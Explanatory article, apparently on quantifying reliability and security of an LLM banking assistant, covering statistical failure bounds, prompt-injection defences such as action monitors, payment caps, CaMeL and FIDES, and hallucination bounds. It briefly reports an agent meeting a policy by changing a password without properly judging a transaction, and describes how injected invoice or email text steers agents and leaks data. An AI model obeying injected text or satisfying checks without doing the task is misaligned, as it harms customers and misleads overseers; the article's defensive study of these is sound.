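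This lower bound can disprove a supplier's claim that a model never gives a certain answer, but it cannot show that a failure is rare enough to accept, and it covers only one fixed prompt. The search also requires access to the model's internal activations, which a bank that buys a closed model usually lacks. The bomb experiment counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, which is a crude test of danger. The rule that an answer with a harmful beginning stays harmful suits banned content better than wrong fees, because an assistant might correct a fee in its next sentence.

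### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Showing through testing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour would take about three billion hours of operation without such a failure. Even with 1,000 copies of the system running in parallel, the test would take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software.

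Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers correct faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need excessive testing. The second is to run several separately written versions of a program, so that the others can compensate when one fails. Multiplying the versions' failure rates to get a combined rate is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing independence at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

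In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing before deployment could not establish such low failure rates in a feasible time. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

These arguments concern very low failure rates, so testing can still demonstrate the rates in the upper rows of the table. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He therefore expects that standards will not make quantification an explicit objective. An organisation that only follows a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk in cases where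 it could have measured reliability. The bank's fee assistant looks like a system whose reliability can be measured.

### What prior evidence can add

A bank usually knows something about an assistant before testing it, such as how an earlier release performed. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor first expresses the knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates those probabilities using the results.

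The starting assumption can matter a great deal. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, give a formula for the chance that a run of future tasks will contain no failure. If the assessor begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and n tests pass, the formula reduces to

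chance that the next m tasks all succeed = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also pass is about one half. At one million conversations a month, the chance of a month without a failure is 0.3%.

Few people believe that a 90% failure rate is as likely as a 0.1% rate, but any other complete set of probabilities is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Zhao lists among the candidates for LLMs, do not require the assessor to specify one. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the worst prior that fits that statement.

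Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Before testing, it has confidence c that the rate is at most 0.01%. In the worst case, a probability of c sits at exactly 0.01%, and the rest sits just above 0.1%, where a faulty assistant is most likely to get through the tests. After n tests without failure, the bank's confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% is at least

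c · 0.9999ⁿ / (c · 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − c) · 0.999ⁿ)

If c is 90%, the bank needs 830 clean tests, compared with 2,995 without prior evidence. If c is 50%, it needs 3,270, which is more than 2,995 because this kind of confidence is a probability about the assistant itself, and the calculation has to include a 50% chance that the assistant is bad.

Strong prior evidence can therefore eliminate most of the testing, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. For a new LLM, it is hard to see what prior evidence would justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of 0.01%. Engineers can't review a model's weights the way they can review the design of a small conventional program. An earlier release's record provides some evidence, but the next release may fail more often.

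### Tests that depend on each other

All these formulas assume that test results are independent once the failure rate is known. LLM tests often break this assumption because conversations may come from the same customer or rely on the same retrieved document. An error in that document can cause many failures. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses correlated in this way can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

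A common approximation for tests that come in groups of equal size is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the bank tests 3,000 conversations in groups of ten and ρ is 0.2, the tests provide about as much information as 1,070 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.28%, nearly three times the 0.1% that the bank would report if it ignored the grouping.

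The 604 cases in the SysMLv2 experiment have this weakness because each of the 151 prompts appears four times, once for each model. If success depended entirely on the prompt, there would be only 151 independent results and the bound would be about 2%. The correct bound is probably between 0.5% and 2%. Repeated runs of the same prompt need similar care because they provide little evidence about other prompts.

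### Tests that differ from real use

A test set can also have the wrong mix of questions. Suppose the bank's 2,995 clean tests include no questions about mortgages, which make up 5% of its conversations. The tests support a failure limit of 0.1% for the other 95%, but the assistant could answer every mortgage question wrongly. The overall limit is therefore about 5.1%.

Testers looking for faults usually choose an unrepresentative mix of cases on purpose. They concentrate on hard or suspicious cases because these reveal more problems, so the number of problems they find is a poor guide to how often customers will meet one. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes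 a failure every five years prevents ten in the same period.

The bank can still use a deliberately difficult test set if it weights the results to match real traffic. Suppose billing disputes make up 5% of traffic but half of a 2,000-conversation test. The assistant fails in 20 of the 1,000 disputes and one of the other 1,000 conversations. The raw failure rate is 1.05%, but weighting each group by its share of traffic gives 0.195%. The bank then needs a confidence bound for the weighted rate. Weighting cannot make up for questions that the test left out.

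A model's failure rate can depend on the wording and format of a question as well as its subject. Sclar and colleagues, in work cited by Zhao, found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. A bank that tidies its customers' questions before testing may therefore measure the wrong rate. It needs to test the wordings and formats that customers use, in realistic proportions.

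An average failure rate can be correct while a small group gets much worse service. If customers who write in Polish account for 1% of conversations, their failure rate could be 10% while the overall rate stays within a 0.1% limit. Zhao therefore argues for assessing reliability separately for specified users and conditions of use. This makes the claim more useful but requires more testing. With ten groups and a limit of 0.1% for each, the bank needs 29,950 tests without a failure instead of 2,995.

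Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reduce this burden by letting related groups share evidence. In a simplified version, the assessor expects a success rate μ for a group and gives this expectation the weight of ν earlier tests. After C successes in N new tests, the estimate is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose the bank has run only 20 tests about mortgage fees, and all succeeded. Based on related questions, it expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, and it gives that expectation the weight of 30 to 100 tests. The estimated success rate is then between 83% and 94%. The full method treats the expected rate (μ) and its weight (ν) as unknown and estimates them from all the groups in the same subject area. It gives a range because the assessor can rarely defend one exact prior.

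The researchers applied the method to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two sets of coding tasks and two sets of reading comprehension tasks. The mix of reading tasks mattered much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for GPT-4o, whose failure rate more than tripled in the earlier example. Sonnet scored 90% on the easier set and 84% on the harder one, so its failure rate would rise only from about 11% to 15% if the share of harder questions rose from 10% to 90%.

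They also simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tests and the correct mix of tasks, the method's median estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. With a mix based on dataset sizes, they ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, slightly further from the true rate. The results for 19,000 tests are harder to trust because two of the ranges of medians lie outside the 90% intervals for the same estimates, which is impossible if both are correct.

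The study had no real usage data, so its usage mixes are assumptions. It also started a fresh session for each task, which excludes long conversations and agents that remember earlier steps. It did not model mistakes in marking the answers. Zhao discusses all these problems but offers a research programme with no new data, and nobody has yet validated the proposed framework as a whole. Zhao concentrates on LLM services and leaves a full method for agents to later work.

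### Judges that make mistakes

Because human review is slow, many testers use another LLM to judge the answers. Suppose this judge misses 10% of failures at random and never raises a false alarm. If the true failure rate is p, the judge reports failures at a rate of 0.9p. If it reports no failures in 2,995 tests, the upper limit on the reported rate is 0.1%, so the upper limit on p is 0.1% divided by 0.9, or about 0.11%.

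The correction is small because the judge misses few failures. If the assistant and the judge both rely on an outdated price list, the judge might miss 90% of the wrong fees, and the limit would rise to 1%. Adding a second judge with the same price list would not help because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

The bank therefore has to measure the judge's miss rate on answers it knows to be wrong, and that measurement is also uncertain. If the judge catches 45 out of 50 wrong answers, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is about 20%. Using this bound raises the limit on the assistant's failure rate to about 0.125%. This combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence, down from 95%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The 50 wrong answers also need to resemble the assistant's real mistakes,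 which are hard to collect if failures are rare.

False alarms are another problem. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good conversations will produce about 30 alarms in 3,000 tests, even if the assistant makes no mistakes. People can check those 30 with little effort, but may also make mistakes. Zhao cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions.

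### A system that changes

A bound applies only to the version the bank tested. Chen and colleagues found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT just months apart.

The bank can respond by taking a fresh random sample from the live service every month. This also keeps the mix of questions up to date, but repeated testing creates more chances to be wrong. If the bank calculates twelve monthly bounds at 95% confidence, and the true rate is always exactly at the limit, there is a 46% chance that at least one bound will be too low. To keep the risk for the whole year below 5%, the bank needs about 5,500 conversations without a failure each month for a limit of 0.1%, instead of 2,995.

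### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Testing on a random sample of inputs can put an upper bound on the average failure rate, weighted by how often each input occurs. But attackers look for the input most likely to make the model fail, however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

Suppose one message in 100,000 makes a bank's assistant reveal account details every time it is sent. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 97% chance of containing no such message. The bank would then claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and the claim would be true, because the average rate is 0.001%. An attacker who discovers the message would still succeed on every attempt. An attacker who had planted a hidden trigger in the training data would not need to search for one.

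The bank should include attacks in its tests because they may reveal weaknesses it can correct. But if 3,000 attacks drawn from a collection all fail, the 0.1% bound applies only to attacks from that collection. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim, which needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

Even if no message had more than a 0.1% chance of causing an unauthorised payment, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For payments, the bank needs a control that holds for every message and every attempt.

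## Prompt injection and limits enforced outside the model

Instructions hidden in an invoice can steer a bank's AI assistant because the model processes them the same way as the bank's own instructions. Training can make the model less likely to follow them, but nothing in the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

### Why the database remedy does not transfer

Databases had a similar weakness. Websites often built commands in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. An attacker could therefore type text that the database ran as part of the command, which is known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats that text as a command.

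David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) why LLMs have no equivalent remedy. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token. He therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges can trick into using its greater privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they cannot do this for an LLM, so prompt injection will remain a residual risk, one that is left after all controls are in place and that someone must accept.

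He advises that systems whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for LLMs. Other deployers should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, and should restrict those tools with ordinary software. He also recommends marking untrusted text, and logging failed tool calls because an attacker usually needs several tries. He warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

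This is expert guidance, not a proof, and he says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Experience so far supports his caution. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past all twelve tested.

### What an action monitor can enforce

The bank can still limit what a successful injection achieves. Theorem 2 of Amer and colleagues gives the exact condition under which an action monitor can enforce a rule. They define a trace as the list of actions a program has taken so far, and a policy as a set of forbidden traces. Every continuation of a forbidden trace is also forbidden. Before each action, the monitor checks the trace that would result and either allows the action or stops the program. An exact monitor stops every action that would make the trace forbidden, and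 no others.

By the theorem, an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given trace is forbidden. Theorem 1 gives the same condition for guards on text, and the proofs are similar.

Rules about actions meet the condition much more easily than rules about meaning. The monitor can enforce "pay only approved payees" by comparing an account number with a list, and a daily cap by adding up the day's payments. Neither check depends on why the model proposed a payment or whether an attacker was involved.

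A monitor also doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it can stop a harmful action when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever take a harmful action.

This works only if the bank can list the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. It does not work if the harm lies in the meaning of a message. Blocking every false statement before delivery would be an undecidable problem for a monitor, as it is for a guard. The bank can therefore guarantee that the assistant pays only recipients on the approved list, but not that everything it tells customers is true.

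### Least privilege, allow-lists and caps

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires. An assistant that only answers questions about fees needs no payment tool, and no injection can make it use a tool it doesn't have.

Some assistants need more access at one moment than at another. David C recommends that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A bank would not let the unknown author of an invoice start payments from a customer's account, so an assistant that has just read the invoice should not be able to start them either.

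Dongol proves a version of this rule for agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any untrusted text. If, by the time of the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call, the injection cannot leak anything that the plan would not have leaked anyway. The computer-checked proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secret data does not affect when the model follows injections. The timing of the withdrawal is essential because if the agent reads an email and then a secret before it gives up its ability to send messages, the email can make it send the secret.

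Withdrawing the payment tool would prevent the assistant from paying the invoice, which the customer may want it to do. The bank can instead restrict the tool with an allow-list, so that the assistant can pay only payees the customer has already approved. Customers have to approve payees through a channel that the model cannot operate, such as a separate screen in the bank's app. If the assistant could add payees itself, an injection could make it add the attacker and then pay them.

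A cap limits the amount. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose two kinds for agents that deal with customers. An agent may take an action a without human approval only if

v(a) ≤ κ

where v(a) is the value of the action, such as the size of a refund, and κ is the ceiling for one action. An agent could still do a lot of damage through many small actions, so they add a ceiling K on the total over a recent period:

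Σ v(a) ≤ K

An action above κ goes to a human approver, and exceeding K stops all unsupervised actions until someone reviews the situation. Neither ceiling depends on the model's confidence, which matters because a model can confidently misread an ambiguous request as permission to pay.

### The bank's worst-case loss

Suppose the monitor allows payments only to approved payees and caps them at £200 a day per account. An account can then lose at most £200 a day through these payments, however the model behaves. This limit does not depend on how often attacks happen or succeed, so the bank does not need to estimate either rate.

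The limit also reduces the average loss. In the earlier example, where each successful attack cost £2,000, capping each loss at £200 would cut the average from 10p to 1p per conversation, or from £100,000 to £10,000 a month. But an attack that nobody notices for ten days can still take £2,000 from one account.

The cap on each account protects the bank as a whole much less. Across 10,000 accounts, the exposure is £2 million a day, and all the accounts could be affected at once because they share one model. Aldridge and Krawciw make the same point about agents built on one vendor's model, since a single update can change them all at once. They recommend monitoring the total across such agents.

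The bank could therefore also cap total payments through the assistant at £50,000 a day. Its guarantee might read: "Payments through the assistant cannot exceed £200 a day from any one account or £50,000 a day from all accounts combined, whatever text the model receives or produces. This assumes that every payment passes through the monitor and that the monitor works as specified."

An attacker who drained £200 from each of 250 accounts would use up the whole £50,000 aggregate cap, and the assistant would then refuse honest customers' payments for the rest of the day. The bank needs another way for those customers to pay. It also has to choose how to measure a day. If the caps reset at midnight, an account can lose £200 just before midnight and another £200 just after. A cap over any 24-hour period prevents this.

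The bank or customer can lose at most the amount sent in a payment, but a trade can lose more or less than its initial value. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), which covers automated cryptocurrency trading, shows how to set a loss limit for trades. If each extra pound of exposure can add at most L pounds of loss in one step, a budget of B pounds of exposure limits the added loss in that step to L × B. Losses can still build up over many steps, so a trading firm also needs a limit on the total.

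### Separating plans from untrusted text

Caps limit the damage, but an attacker can still use up the allowance. A better design also makes it harder for a document to cause payments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility.

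| Pattern | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing from within the results, though a user's message can lead to the wrong choice |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
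| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple value, such as yes or no | Make the value for its own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools | Change the information that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any software processes untrusted text | Change the data that the program handles |
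| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence an earlier step, such as a database query |

A bank's fee assistant could use the action selector pattern. The model would translate "What do you charge for transfers to Poland?" into a request for the right page of the price list, and ordinary software would display the page. Handling an invoice needs a more flexible pattern, because the assistant has to get the payment details from the untrusted document.

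CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program to do the task. Whenever the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a second model, which has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program, records which data each value depends on, and checks each tool call against a security policy.

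To carry out the request "pay this invoice", the program might open the file, use the second model to extract the payee and amount, and request one payment. Text hidden in the invoice could change the payee or the amount, but could not add a second payment or an email. If the program contained a choice, such as paying immediately when the invoice is overdue, the hidden text could influence which option it took. With the allow-list and the cap also in place, the worst result is a wrong payment of up to £200 to a payee the customer has approved.

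Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that require several agents. Running each agent under CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format. They also ran CaMeL without security policies, and adding these could have blocked more tasks. In the evaluation in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also significantly slower than lightweight defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

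### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL's protection applies to one agent at a time. Suppose the bank has separate agents for reading documents, making payments, and coordinating the other two. The coordinator might include a summary of an invoice in its request to the payment agent. The payment agent treats the whole request as trusted instructions, so an injection in the summary can change its plan, even though CaMeL protects each agent individually.

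Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a working system of three agents and proved that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that users can ask for tasks in which one tool's output goes into a request to another agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends instructions and data separately to another, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

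The tests of both versions covered four simulated settings, including banking, with 949 attacked tasks for each of the five models. Attacks succeeded on 12.9% of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 36.1%, 0.5% and zero. On the earlier set of professional tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

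Even if all the trials were independent, no successful attacks in 949 trials would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on each model's attack success rate, and only for similar attacks. GPT-5.5 also had no successful attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as immunity. The reason to expect multi-CaMeL to resist a new attack is that it keeps untrusted text out of the planning models' input.

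### Tracking where information comes from

An agent whose plan contains only permitted actions can still send information to the wrong person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes access control, which decides whether an agent may use a tool, from information-flow control, which tracks data as they move through the system. It recommends adding information-flow control to least privilege.

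*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who could read every part may read it. For example, if a customer and her adviser may read one document, and the adviser and the fraud team may read another, only the adviser may read a summary of both.

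Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One rule could allow a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data. Another could allow a message only if every recipient may read all the information used to produce it. The bank can apply stricter rules to some details than to others, for example by requiring the recipient's address to come from trusted data but allowing untrusted text in the message.

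With simple tracking, a single untrusted email makes the agent's whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks most useful actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can query an isolated LLM with no tools for information about the email's contents.

The software can also restrict that LLM's answer to yes or no. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry a new instruction. The policy may therefore allow the planning model to use the answer, for example to determine whether an email asks for a meeting.

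Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare FIDES with a basic agent without this protection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. After they removed results that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. No attack succeeded against either agent with the checks on. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

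| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the drop in task completion caused by the checks, except in travel, where most tasks used tools that the policy allowed anyway and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in travel to 68%.

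A stronger model would help less in banking. Costa and colleagues classify only about 56% of the banking tasks as ones a fixed sequence of steps can complete, and FIDES already completed 52.5% of all the banking tasks. Many of the others require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is supposed to prevent. Restricted answers might make some of these tasks possible, but the researchers did not use them in the evaluation. A bank that wants its assistant to follow instructions in customers' documents must either accept some risk of injection or ask someone to confirm each action.

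*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different arrangements of agents without running an LLM, and found that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. This supports keeping the bank's payment tool away from the agent that reads documents.

### Wrong policies and permitted harm

A monitor enforces the policy that the bank wrote, even if the policy is wrong. If an employee enters a cap of £2,000 instead of £200, the monitor will allow ten times the intended loss. More detailed policies can express more of what the bank wants, but they also leave more room for mistakes. *SPA* (2026) points out that in systems with separate rules for individual tools, the guarantee depends on every rule being correct and complete. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that people outside an agent's development team help set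 its ceilings, and that the bank review those ceilings as carefully as its other risk limits.

One of the FIDES tests shows how an agent can satisfy a policy without doing the task properly. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never read the untrusted transaction descriptions. It judged one transaction suspicious because of its size, which was trusted information, and changed the password. This complied with the policy, even though a large payment is not necessarily suspicious.

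Attackers can also do harm with actions that the policy permits. Paying the right electricity company twice could leave a customer without money for rent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injection can make an agent that is allowed to send email leak sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message. Rules about recipients reduce this risk, but the assistant could still send the wrong information to someone entitled to read it.

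It can be hard to define which leaks count as a failure. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never follows untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can use it to distinguish only secrets they could also distinguish through the reference agent. An agent that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes this test even if an injection triggers the message, because a genuine request would have had the same result. It fails if the injection makes it add a password reset code to the message.

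This definition can accept a serious leak. Suppose a service tells anyone whether a guessed PIN is correct. An injection that reveals the whole PIN passes the test because, for any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart, even though a single guess reveals very little. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version of the test. A bank that relies on such a proof needs to check which version the proof uses.

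### Misleading text

None of these controls guarantees that the text an agent produces is correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated LLM return an empty summary. The planning model still follows the right steps, but the user receives a useless message.

For the bank, a misleading summary could be worse than an empty one. A forged letter might lead the assistant to tell a customer that an urgent payment is due. The customer could then make the payment in the bank's app, where the assistant's £200 cap does not apply. FIDES can block untrusted text from certain messages, but that would also stop the assistant summarising letters from outside the bank. The bank can at least label these summaries as based on unverified documents, and state in its guarantee that the caps cover only payments made through the assistant.

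### Flaws in the monitor

The guarantee also fails if payments can bypass the monitor or if the monitor has a fault. For example, two requests for £150 might arrive at the same time. If the monitor checks both before recording either, each appears to be within the £200 cap, and £300 leaves the account. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the remaining allowance and reserve the amount in one indivisible step.

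Some caps also depend on estimates. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which LLM agents overran their budgets and describes a monitor that caps spending on LLM services. The monitor reserves the highest expected cost of each call in advance and refuses any call that would exceed the budget. The cap holds only if the estimate is high enough and the provider respects its own limit on output length. It can fail if the provider raises prices during a session. Payments are easier to cap because the amount is known in advance, but the monitor must still convert foreign currencies and include fees.

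Dongol lists seven assumptions that a real system must satisfy for the proofs to apply. They include that the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which is false if an agent has a web browser that bypasses it. Starting a new session must also clear everything the model retains from earlier untrusted text. Finally, attackers must not be able to write to sources that the system treats as trusted. This assumption fails if the system trusts a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations, or if an attacker can alter the bank's document store.

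These conditions are demanding, but engineers can check them. A payment monitor can be a short conventional program with a fixed set of rules. The bank can review all its code, test it at and around each limit, and inspect the network settings to confirm that there is no other route to the payment system.

### Routine human approval

The bank could ask a person to approve every payment, but how much this helps depends on what the person sees and how often. Dongol compares approval of a tool with approval of an exact call. If a customer approves only the sending of "a message", an injection can use that approval to send private data. If she approves a message with a particular recipient and text, the monitor will refuse any other. Even then, an attacker who can see when the message leaves may learn whether some private data match the message, because an injected copy can go out slightly earlier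 than planned. For payments, the screen should show the payee and amount from the request that the monitor will enforce, not the model's description of them.

People also stop paying attention when almost every request is harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues also raise concerns about confirmation fatigue. Amer and colleagues add that an approval step provides responsible oversight only if people have the information, time and authority to challenge the system.

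Suppose the assistant prepares 10,000 payments a day and staff spend 30 seconds checking each one. That takes about 83 hours, more than ten people's working days, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to compare an invoice with a customer's history. If staff check only the 1% of payments that exceed a cap, one person can spend about five minutes on each.

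## Hallucination and statistical limits on false claims

A payment cap does not stop the bank's assistant from quoting the wrong fee. No software can check every statement for truth, so for most hallucinations the bank needs a limit on how often they occur. It has to decide what to count before it can set that limit.

### False claims and unsupported claims

A claim is false if it does not match the facts, and unsupported if it does not follow from the documents the bank gave the model. "Transfers to Poland cost £5" is true but unsupported if the fee is £5 but those documents don't state it. It is supported but false if the £5 figure comes from a price list that is out of date or that someone has tampered with.

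Checking whether a document supports a claim means comparing two texts. Ordinary software can do part of this exactly, for example by confirming that a quoted sentence appears in the document. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, can do the rest, though it makes some errors. Checking whether a claim is true requires a trusted record of the facts. The bank has such a record for its fees, but not for whether a loan suits a particular customer.

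In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a lower bound on hallucination that applies to facts a model has to recall from training. When the model works from a source document, they see no statistical reason why it must make unsupported claims, because anyone who can recognise such claims can filter them out.

### A lower bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. A model cannot work these out from general rules, so it must guess any it has not seen in training. If 20% of the training examples state facts that appear only once in the data, then about 20% of new examples would state facts that do not appear in the data, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

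A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. A calibrated model will make statements about unfamiliar facts roughly as often as people do, but without knowing which are true. If false versions greatly outnumber true ones, most of these statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

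hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

Here, s is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, m is the miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of true facts to possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the training data has no errors, each document contains at most one such fact, the model is given no prompt, and unseen facts are on average equally likely to be true.

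The bound is uninformative for birthdays, because each has only 364 wrong dates and the term it subtracts, 300/364, is already 82%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers prompts and the answer "I don't know", and that works with only 364 wrong dates. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them birthdays that appear only once, the error rate is at least about 18% minus the model's miscalibration. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

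These bounds apply to base models, which have not yet had alignment training. Even a base model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but its output then looks nothing like the training data, so the miscalibration term becomes large and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

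The bounds also leave room for improvement on facts that appear often. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity. Some errors come from a weak model and disappear with a better one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. A bank's current fees are more like birthdays. A model that has not seen them cannot work them out by reasoning, so the bank has to supply its price list.

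### Tests that reward guessing

Alignment training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who optimise their models for such tests therefore reward guessing.

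They propose that each test question state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A bank could set t from its own costs. If a correct answer saves £1 of staff time and a wrong one costs £9 to fix, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be correct. This requires a reliable estimate of p. Kalai and colleagues reprint results in which GPT-4's confidence was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

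### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a more sweeping conclusion with a different kind of proof. They list all possible questions and all the models in some set, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. They then define the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

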